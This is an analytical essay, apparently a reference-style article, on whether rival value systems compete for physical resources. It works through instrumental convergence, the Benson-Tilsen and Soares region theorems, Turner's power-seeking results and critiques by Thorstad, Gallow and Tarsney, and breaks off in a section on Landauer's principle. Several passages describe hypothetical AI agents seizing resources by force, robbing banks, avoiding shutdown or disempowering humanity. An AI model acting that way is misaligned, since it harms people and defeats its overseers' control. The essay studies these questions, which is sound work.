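# Do Rival Value Systems Compete for the Same Physical Resources?

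## What it means for two value systems to compete for resources

A value system is a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. A person, a group or an artificial agent can hold one, and it can rank futures by anything, such as the amount of happiness in the world, the survival of a forest or the number of paperclips. Two value systems compete for resources when the same matter, energy or other physical means would help bring about the futures each ranks highly, but there is too little for both. The subject belongs partly to moral philosophy and partly to bargaining theory. Writers on the long-term future have asked how people or machines with different aims might divide a planet or, at the largest scale, every galaxy that spacecraft from Earth could reach.

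Value systems can disagree without competing for resources. Two neighbours can disagree about whether God exists and never want the same strip of land. People who agree about nearly everything can still go to court over a hedge. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### Rankings, optima and means

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, considers only complete rankings, in which, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. The rankings must also satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. Transitivity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Continuity and independence govern how the ranking treats gambles. Together, these axioms let us assign each future a number, and the numbers show how much better one future is than another. If extinction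 is set at 0 and the best future at 1, a future with a value of 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. The arithmetic below does not apply to moral views that violate these axioms, such as those on which some outcomes are not comparable.

The optimum of a value system is the physically possible future it ranks highest. Someone who would like an infinite number of happy people therefore still has an optimum, limited by the matter and energy within reach. In many value systems, a large number of other futures are almost as good as the optimum. Such a system leaves far more room for others than one whose second-best future is much worse than its best.

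Philosophers distinguish what is valuable "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*) from what is valuable because it leads to something else. In writing about goals, these are usually called final and instrumental value. In a standard example from *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. A second agent might care in the same way about staples. The two would then have indifferent values, meaning that neither places any final value, good or bad, on what the other produces. The paperclip-maker does not care how many staples exist, but the steel wire in them has instrumental value to it because the wire could be made into paperclips.

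Both agents value steel only as a means to their final goals. Bostrom generalises this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical definition of what it is not to care about a place. They divide the universe into regions, numbered 1 to n, each of which is in some state s_i. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

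U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent is indifferent to region i if the term U_i is constant, so that no change in the region alters the total. It then acts there only instrumentally, to gain resources for use in other regions. If the staple warehouse is region 7, the paperclip-maker's U_7 is constant as long as nobody makes paperclips there, so the paperclip-maker has no reason to leave the wire where it is.

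### A test for rivalry

Let R be the total amount of some input, say 100 tonnes of steel. Value system A receives an amount r, and value system B receives the rest, R − r. Let V_A(r) be the best result, according to ranking A, that anyone could achieve with r, and let V_B(R − r) be the best result, according to ranking B, that anyone could achieve with the rest. A and B are rivals over the input at that division if giving A more would raise V_A and giving B more would raise V_B. Moving a tonne from one to the other then lowers the best result the loser can reach.

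Suppose a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker divide 100 tonnes of material. Each paperclip or staple weighs one gram, so a tonne makes a million of either. If the paperclip-maker gets r tonnes, it can make r million paperclips, and the staple-maker can make (100 − r) million staples. They compete for every tonne, however the total is divided. Both hold linear values, meaning that twice the resources yield twice the value, without limit.

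If the staple-maker instead wants only ten million staples, its value is satiable, meaning it can be almost fully satisfied with a limited amount of resources. If the staple-maker holds 40 tonnes, 30 of them can go to the paperclip-maker at no loss to anybody, so the two don't compete for those 30. If the staple-maker has less than ten tonnes, both would gain from more, and they compete again. If the paperclip-maker also has a limit, at sixty million clips, the two together need 70 tonnes, which leaves 30 tonnes unused and no reason to compete.

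Whether two value systems compete therefore depends on the input and on the division. The same two systems can be rivals over steel but not over land, or rivals over steel only when it is scarce. It also depends on substitutes, because V_A and V_B are the best results achievable by any method. If aluminium is available and makes staples that are almost as good, taking away the staple-maker's steel hardly lowers V_B.

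### Indifferent, opposed, or drawing on different things

The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker are indifferent to each other's products and are rivals only because both want the same steel.

Two value systems are opposed if what one produces is bad in itself by the other's standards, regardless of the resources it uses. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most wildlife habitats disappear. If the ecologists had a planet of their own that the welfarists had no other use for, the welfarists would still regard what happens there as a loss. In the notation above, the welfarists' result depends both on their own share and on what the ecologists do with theirs, so the simple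 test captures only part of the conflict.

A third pair of value systems might hardly compete at all. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could all get a good future, describes a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own kind of utopia, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and each side gets a future very close to the best it could have had. The two groups draw on distinct inputs, meaning places, times, or kinds of matter or structure that one value system needs and the other can give up at little loss. The utilitarians would still gain something from the Milky Way, so by the strict test the two groups remain rivals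 over it. But *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies our descendants could affect at 20 billion, so a utilitarian who gives up one of them gives up about a twenty-billionth of the total.

Forethought lists several differences of this sort that could last even in a technologically advanced society. Some groups might want star systems with rocky planets in the habitable zone, while others want to preserve beautiful stretches of the cosmos. Some might have place-bound values, meaning that they care far more about what happens in one region, such as our own solar system, than in distant galaxies. Groups might also differ in pure time preference, the tendency to value a good less merely because it comes later. A group with a strong time preference will give up far-future resources for little in return, while a group with none can wait for them.

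The similarity between two value systems is a poor guide to which of these relations holds. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is very important but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because she and Bob want the same part of life for incompatible purposes.

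### One hundred galaxies

Economists describe the limits of such deals with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither value system can do better without the other doing worse. A small case shows how it works. There are 100 identical galaxies and two linear values, A and B, indifferent to each other. A galaxy devoted to A is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, and the reverse holds for a galaxy devoted to B. If A has a galaxies and B has the rest, then

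V_A = a and V_B = 100 − a, so V_A + V_B = 100.

On a graph with V_A along one axis and V_B along the other, these outcomes lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), called the frontier. In outcomes below the frontier, some galaxies go to waste, and no outcomes lie above it.

Once the two sides have used every galaxy, no exchange of galaxies can benefit both. Because the galaxies are identical, trading one for one changes nothing, and trading two for one leaves one side with fewer galaxies than before. The two sides can still bargain, but only over how many galaxies each receives.

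Tomasik uses the same straight line to represent a fight in which the winner takes everything. If A wins with probability p, A can expect 100p galaxies and B can expect 100(1 − p). Two linear value systems that split the galaxies according to their chances of winning therefore do no better on average than if they had fought, as long as the fight destroys nothing. The ecologists and welfarists can do better. The ecologists, as Tomasik imagines them, care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists can concentrate on removing the animals the ecologists would miss least. With made-up but reasonable figures, each side gets 60 out of 100 for certain, compared with an average of 50 from an even fight, so their frontier bulges above the straight line.

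Something similar happens with the galaxies when the two sides want different ones. If only the fifty nearest are useful to A and only the fifty farthest to B, the frontier shrinks to a single point at which each side gets as much as it could under any division.

The straight line also assumes that no galaxy can serve both value systems at once. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how even people with linear values could gain by producing something that everyone values.

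### Two uses of "resource-compatible"

Recent writing uses the term "resource-compatible" for two different situations. In Forethought's essay, two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. Its example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which would please people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. These two groups' views are compatible even if both groups want every galaxy, because the same galaxy could be used to satisfy both.

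*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in October 2025, uses "resource compatibility" for the case in which different values can be satisfied with different resources. It contrasts mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties, with exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values could be 99% satisfied with resources near Earth, and exotic values 99% satisfied with those of distant galaxies and the far future, so the two would not need the same galaxies. In reply to a reader, the essay's author adds that the claim is about the values people actually hold and is not a necessary truth, since one can always construct a preference ranking for which it fails.

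Either property can hold without the other. The blissful and wise society could exist in a universe with a single galaxy, where there would be nothing to divide. In the Milky Way arrangement, the common-sense utopia and the utilitarian one might have no features in common. Whether rival value systems need the same physical resources is a question about what *Stratified Utopia* calls compatibility, though "distinct inputs" is a less ambiguous name.

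### Rival optima and rival agents

So far, rivalry has been a relation between two rankings. Whether it holds depends on what the rankings favour and what physics allows, so it can hold even if one person has both. *Stratified Utopia* begins with one person who likes weekend parties and also wants to maximise total wellbeing. His two values will not lead to a war, but an hour or a galaxy used for one is unavailable for the other.

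Rivalry between agents is about behaviour, such as whether they fight, steal, threaten, trade or leave each other alone. Agents whose optima exclude each other may still have good reason to keep the peace. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. If a war between equals would destroy ten of the hundred galaxies, each side can expect 45 from fighting and can have 50 by agreement, though their values would still compete for all hundred. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, such a peace lasts only as long as trade and cooperation bring agents more than taking the resources by force.

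Agents can also clash when their preferred outcomes are largely compatible. The common-sense majority may not trust the utilitarians to stay out of the Milky Way, and may start collecting distant galaxies as a precaution. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that cares only about its home planet would still have reasons to gather resources far beyond it, including to build ever stronger defences. Such an agent would take less if it had nobody to fear, so a reliable treaty could remove that part of the conflict. In the case of the two linear values and their hundred identical galaxies, a treaty can at most save the resources that a war would use up.

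## Why values that are indifferent to each other end up wanting the same things

The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker compete because both use steel, and they would stop competing if the staple-maker switched to aluminium. According to the general argument for rivalry, value systems cannot avoid competition so easily, because achieving whatever they rank highest takes matter, energy and computation, which sufficiently advanced technology can turn into nearly anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Nick Bostrom, developed the argument to predict how advanced AI systems would behave, and philosophers still dispute whether it succeeds. As a claim about what different values require, whoever holds them, the argument rests on fewer assumptions and withstands most of the criticism.

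### From any goal to the same few inputs

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot needs computers to search for moves, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that money for chess books and tutors would help it. So it has a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks, although its goal mentions neither.

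In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book on superintelligence, makes a similar point with the example of drivers, who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel sometimes.

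Fuel is useful to every driver, but steel, farmland and libraries serve some goals much better than others. Technology therefore matters a great deal in Bostrom's version of the argument. He points out that a resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it. Someone with only hand tools has little use for a second mountain, but with mature technology, time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. An agent could turn them into living things, computers that let it think faster or for longer, or whole simulated civilisations. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

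In the earlier notation, this means that V_A(r), the best result by ranking A achievable with an amount r of resources, keeps rising as r grows. Suppose the same is true of B. A joule that powers A's computers cannot also power B's, so the two are rivals by the test given earlier, even though neither ranking depends on the other's product.

An agent may prefer to have more resources but not pursue them, because getting them may take more effort than they are worth. Bostrom expects that effort to shrink once engineers can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that make copies of themselves from local material. One successful launch could then start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight gain from distant matter would justify the effort. He adds that agents without such technology may do better to leave the matter alone, and that a latecomer may find everything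 already taken. He also says that the strategic considerations are poorly understood when several agents have similar powers. None of these caveats brings A's optimum any closer to B's. Even a latecomer that never launches a probe would have done better, by its own ranking, with a few galaxies to itself.

Omohundro also has a "resource balance principle", which helps to explain why indifference gives so little protection. An efficient agent divides its resources among k uses so that the last unit adds equally to its utility in each of them:

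∂U/∂r_1 = ∂U/∂r_2 = … = ∂U/∂r_k

If an extra unit of resources would add more utility in one use than in the others, the agent gains by shifting resources into that use. Omohundro applies this principle to an agent's own subsystems, but it also applies to matter outside the agent. Wood standing in a forest adds nothing to the chess robot's utility, so any use that adds something is an improvement. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the danger as "not malice, but indifference".

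The claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Other goals provide that reason only for a time. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, once speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Once it had a proof, a machine with only that goal would have little further use for computers. How widely the claim holds therefore depends on how many of the values worth considering are open-ended.

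### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into theorems using a model with the utility function described earlier, which has one term U_i for each region i of the universe. At each time step, the agent allocates some of its pool of resources to regions and chooses an action in every region. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated to it. Each action changes the region's state and returns some resources to the pool. One action, halting, is always available and requires no resources.

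"Resource" here covers energy, matter, machines, techniques, and anything else the agent must have before it can reach a distant region. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the largest sum of U_i over the final states.

A null action is one that brings in no resources beyond those the agent put into the region. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns at least what it used and at least one step brings in something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. (Taken strictly, their definition requires a time step long enough to include that return.) A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources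 that the plan leaves unused there.

Theorem 1. Suppose b is an optimal strategy, region i offers a cheap lunch compatible with b, and U_i is constant, so the agent is indifferent to that region. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

To prove this, suppose b takes nothing from the region, and add the cheap lunch to b. The agent can still do everything it did before in the other regions, and because U_i is constant, the sum does not change. The new strategy is therefore also optimal. This shows only that the agent might take the resources, since leaving them alone is equally good. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so when there is one, the result holds whatever the agent values in the other regions.

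Theorem 2. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a plan b for those regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources b needs. If U_i is constant, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

The region has a constant value, u_i. A strategy that takes nothing from the region can reach at most u + u_i, while combining the cheap lunch with b reaches U(b) + u_i, which is greater. So the conclusion is now that the agent will take something from the region, rather than that it might.

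Theorem 3 extends Theorem 2 to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δu_i = max |U_i(s) − U_i(s′)|, the difference in utility between the agent's most and least preferred states of the region. If U(b) > u + Δu_i and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region i. The agent will still draw on the region's resources if they are worth enough elsewhere.

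The assumptions matter more than the proofs, which are short. In the model, extra resources never hurt because the agent can leave them unallocated, but real stockpiles need guarding and upkeep. The model also adds up utility region by region, so it can't represent an agent that values a farm beside a wilderness more than the two apart. The cheap-lunch condition excludes regions that take more resources to exploit than they yield, which may include well-defended ones. Theorem 2 requires a better plan b, with U(b) > u, so it does not apply to an agent that can already get everything it wants.

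The conclusion also does not imply that the agent will take resources by force, since a non-null action could be either stripping a region bare or buying timber from the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to the roboticist J. Storrs Hall and the AI researcher Mark Waser, who had both argued that powerful machines would cooperate because trade would benefit them. In the model, however, the agent trades only as long as force would not bring it more.

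Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best strategy and stands outside the universe it acts on, and that their model does not explicitly include a second agent of similar power. These assumptions seriously limit the model's use in forecasting what a real machine would do, but they matter less for a claim about rival rankings. V_A is by definition the best result that anyone could achieve with a given share, so a perfect planner is the right standard for it.

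### Eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. 0 and 1 stand for ordered matter, and X for used-up matter. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per time step, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

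Suppose region g holds four 0s, region h holds four 1s, and an agent cares only about the number of 1s in g. Using g alone, it can burn two of the bits and use the energy to flip the other two, which leaves two 1s. If it instead burns all four bits of h, it gets four units of energy, enough to flip every bit in g, and its result rises from 2 to 4. For a second value system, which ranks futures by the number of 1s in h, the result falls from 4 to 0.

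Burning is a free lunch, since it needs no energy and yields some. With u = 2 and U(b) = 4, the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, so every optimal strategy for the agent takes something from h. The table gives the best result in g for each number of bits burned in h.

| Bits burned in h | Most 1s possible in g | 1s left in h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

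Burning just one bit of h doesn't help. To end with three 1s in g, the agent needs three units of energy, one from burning the remaining bit of g and two from h. Excluding wasteful choices, each additional 1 in g means two fewer in h. The frontier is a straight line, as it was with the hundred galaxies, but here the two results add up to 6 at one end and 4 at the other. The side that takes the resources gains less than the other side loses, but it still does better by its own ranking.

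Now suppose the agent also cares a little about h, valuing each 1 there at w. Leaving h alone gives it 2 + 4w, burning two bits gives 3 + 2w, and burning all four gives 4. It burns all four if w is below 1/2 and leaves h untouched if w is above 1/2, even if it still values a 1 in h well below a 1 in g. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since Δu_h is 4w and 4 > 2 + 4w exactly when w < 1/2.

An agent can also care about a region and ruin it for those who live there. Suppose the inhabitants of h prize the pattern 0101, and the agent wants as many 1s in h as possible. It burns the first 0 and uses the energy to flip the second, which leaves X111. The region now has three 1s instead of two, so it has improved by the agent's standards, but the inhabitants have lost their pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect something similar to happen to humans, whose preferences are complicated and unlikely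 to match the extreme arrangement that a powerful optimiser with another goal would choose.

The model also counters the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. An agent that always wants more energy would find sunlight on Earth just as useful even if it could also collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. Abundance elsewhere would protect a region only if the agent had enough, or if exploiting the region used more resources than it yielded.

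### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any price

Bostrom's official statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims, that some means would help achieve a wide range of goals and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

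Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. This is a good example of why we can't infer that an agent will do something from the fact that it would be useful. It is less relevant to indifferent values, because someone who cares about the bank's customers is not indifferent to them. In the terms of Theorem 3, his Δu_i is large. Even with his scruples, he and a customer cannot both have the same money.

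Thorstad (2024) objects, in a longer version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that Benson-Tilsen and Soares establish a claim about tradeoffs rather than about instrumental convergence. Their agent strips a region of resources if it expects to gain more by using them elsewhere, and whether a real agent would accept that exchange depends on what it values. That describes Theorem 3 fairly, but a claim about tradeoffs is what we need to determine whether two rankings conflict.

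Thorstad also doubts that designers would produce agents with so little concern for people. He agrees that some misalignment is likely, but not all misalignment is dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The worrying cases require agents that hardly mind human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined such an agent, a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. The model refused to infect anyone and gave moral reasons.

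That exchange is now weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act with real resources in hand, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, is far behind current systems, and was answering a hypothetical question in a chat. Even without it, anyone who expects an AI to have extreme values needs to explain how its training would produce them. But that argument is about which values future agents will hold. If future agents turn out to be considerate, fewer indifferent values will have powerful agents behind them, though pursuing any two values that are indifferent to each other will still require the same energy.

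Two further objections have a similarly limited reach. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its present goals. If they are right, an agent might drift from making paperclips to making staples without being irrational, but it would want steel both before and after. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The test for rivalry supplies a narrow account sufficient for its purpose, since an input counts only if more of it raises the best result that the ranking allows.

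### Desires drawn at random

Much like Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and might fail anyway. An argument about behaviour therefore has to include the drawbacks and risks of acquiring the means. Gallow adds that this objection can't be answered by saying a superintelligence would find the drawbacks small. A drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the agent's desires.

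Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents each desire as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. When Sia has n options, he calls an act convergent in a weak sense if her chance of choosing it is greater than 1 in n. He first proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. He notes that this alone doesn't threaten instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what is likely.

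"Instrumental Divergence" finds that Sia, a hypothetical artificial agent whose desires are chosen at random, is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. It finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay her.

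The milk case shows that whether an agent would pursue a resource may reveal little about whether it needs that resource. Sia has no reason to build a faster van, but she would do better with one if it were waiting outside, ready to drive. Two errand-runners with different customers could compete for that van, even though neither would try to build one. The example does show that a goal of this kind soon runs out of uses for more resources, since a thousand extra vans would not bring the milk any sooner.

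Gallow also notes that if an agent gives up nothing to get an ability, having it can never make the agent worse off. This is as true of a supply of birthday candles as of power, and it gives no reason to expect superintelligent machines to collect birthday candles. Similarly, two value systems compete for an input only if having more of it would make the best result each can achieve strictly better, rather than just no worse.

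The random draw is open to dispute. Gallow told critics online that he would expect them to object there, since the rest is standard expected utility theory, and asked which other distribution they had in mind. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, suggests one. It calls a class of strategies convergent if, for most compactly describable goals, the best strategy is likely to fall within that class. A function picked at random from all the functions on possible worlds would almost always be too jumbled to sum up in a sentence, while "Make paperclips", "maximise happiness" and "keep the forests as they are" are all short descriptions. Most values that people hold, or would deliberately give to a machine, are closer to these, so results about random desires may be a poor guide to them.

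### Counting options

The best-known attempt to prove that agents seek power counts options. Alexander Turner and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, and Thorstad sets out a simplified version. An agent moves among finitely many states and collects a reward R in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy that starts from state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of s as the average value that an agent could reach from there over the rewards it might have, leaving out the reward for s itself:

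Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. One theorem compares the paths an agent can take through the states from two starting points, s and s′. If the paths from s include a relabelled copy of all the paths from s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions. "Most" is defined here by swapping a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, then counting how many of the resulting functions favour s and how many favour s′. A second theorem extends the result to the agent's choices, showing that under similar conditions, moving to the place with more options is optimal for most reward functions.

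Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other four. Most of these reward functions therefore favour entering the room, because it contains two of the three states.

Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad replies that neither the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources nor the step from there to disempowering humanity has been proved. An agent that keeps its options open may use them for good ends, such as saving whales.

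He also applies the counting argument to a case of his own, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can roam Dreamland but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. The reasoning that was supposed to show that machines resist shutdown would then imply that most of them would choose Dreamland. One could answer that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states doesn't tell us what the agent would choose, which undermines the original argument as well.

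Thorstad's last criticism is that swapping an agent's rewards does not explain how the agent behaves. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have become a robber, because he did not get his values by a random shuffle when he was growing up. The same is true of an AI that learns its values in training.

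These criticisms seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts. They don't affect the claim that optima compete for the same resources, mainly because the theorems never supported it. Counting states doesn't measure energy or mass. The count would be the same whether the room and Dreamland ran on one computer or each needed a galaxy.

### When more power means more for every goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is true in the idea. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and face a series of choices and chance events. At each point in the series, an agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of these lotteries. Tarsney then asks what an agent with random utilities would choose. He assumes only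 that the randomness favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences except complete indifference to what happens.

"Wide range" can mean several things. One set of lotteries may include everything in another and add to it, as with the extra birthday candles. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set, but it might not if it doesn't care for the added lotteries.

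Tarsney's stronger condition is that the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and the larger set must surround the smaller one with some margin on all sides. An agent with random utilities then chooses the larger set with probability 1. Any agent that prefers some outcome to another can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the margin keeps the improved lottery within the larger set.

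Tarsney's proof yields a fact about rankings, though Tarsney presents it as a result about choice. If additional resources widen the set of possible lotteries in every direction, they raise the best attainable result for every value system that is not wholly indifferent. For a value system A with resources r, this best result, V_A(r), rises with r whether A favours paperclips, prayer or wild salmon. If the supply is fixed, any two such value systems are rivals for it, whether their holders are greedy, scrupulous or lazy.

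He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and has equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An easily pleased agent, for whom three outcomes are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to make the best one more likely. If each held the position the other prefers, both would gain by swapping.

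Tarsney concludes that an AI agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would usually be tempted by it, because absolute power includes every other kind of power. Tarsney also concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about how AI systems behave in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

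He also notes that power in his sense need not be rivalrous. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them can bring about any order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. This stops being true once they want different toppings and stop giving way. Matter and energy are rivalrous however willing people are to give way, since two friends cannot eat the same slice.

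The case for rivalry therefore depends on whether real resources meet the interior condition. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power as candidates, but he calls the connection somewhat tenuous, because supposing that a resource improves the prospects of every goal takes a good deal of idealisation. Energy from a distant star helps anyone who values ancient forest only if they can turn it into something they count as ancient forest or use it to protect the forest already standing.

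## Matter, energy, negentropy and computation: can values want different ones?

Writers who argue that almost any goal calls for resources tend to list space, time, matter and free energy together. But different goals may need them in very different proportions. A sculptor mainly needs stone, while a computer, once built, mainly needs power. If one side could take the stone and the other the power, they would have little reason to compete. How well this division works depends on whether anyone can turn stone into power, and how much they lose in the process.

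### Four inputs and their limits

Matter here means atoms and the particles inside them, which physicists call baryonic matter. Statues, bodies and computer memory are all made of it, and the supply is limited by how much anyone can reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on whether alien civilisations might be lying dormant, estimates that a region the size of a supercluster of galaxies contains about 3.3 × 10^47 kilograms. Planets and other solid bodies make up about 0.001% of that mass, stars about 0.8%, and thin gas between the galaxies 14%. Nearly all the rest is dark matter, which astronomers know only through its gravity. It probably can't form machines or memory, though people might one day get energy from it.

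Energy never runs out in the strict sense, because every process conserves it. Matter is itself a store of energy, in the amount E = mc², so a kilogram of anything holds about 9 × 10^16 joules. But energy that has spread out evenly as lukewarm heat can't do any work. What people use up is negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy S and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy:

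negentropy = S_max − S

Suppose one bucket holds a kilogram of water at 87 °C and another holds a kilogram at 7 °C. An engine can run on the heat that flows from the hot bucket to the cold one. If all the work it does ends up as heat in the same two buckets, both finish at 47 °C. They hold the same amount of energy as at the start, but they can no longer run an engine because there is no temperature difference between them. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, criticise Sandberg and his co-authors for treating all the energy in a store as available for work.

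Computation requires matter for the memory and machinery, negentropy to keep the machinery running, and time. In *Our Next Billion Years*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports the quantum computing researcher Seth Lloyd's finding that a one-kilogram computer could store at most about 10^31 bits and perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A more practical design, with one bit per atom, would store about 10^25 bits per kilogram. Anyone who wants computation therefore needs both matter and negentropy, in a ratio that depends on what the computer is for.

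### Landauer's principle

Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat, a limit that follows from two laws of thermodynamics.

Suppose a memory holds N random bits. It could be in any of 2^N patterns, so its entropy is Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. After erasure only one pattern is possible, and the entropy is zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least Nk ln 2. If they are at temperature T, they gain that much entropy by absorbing heat equal to T times the gain. Since energy is conserved, somebody has to supply this heat as work. For a single bit, the least work is

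E = kT ln 2

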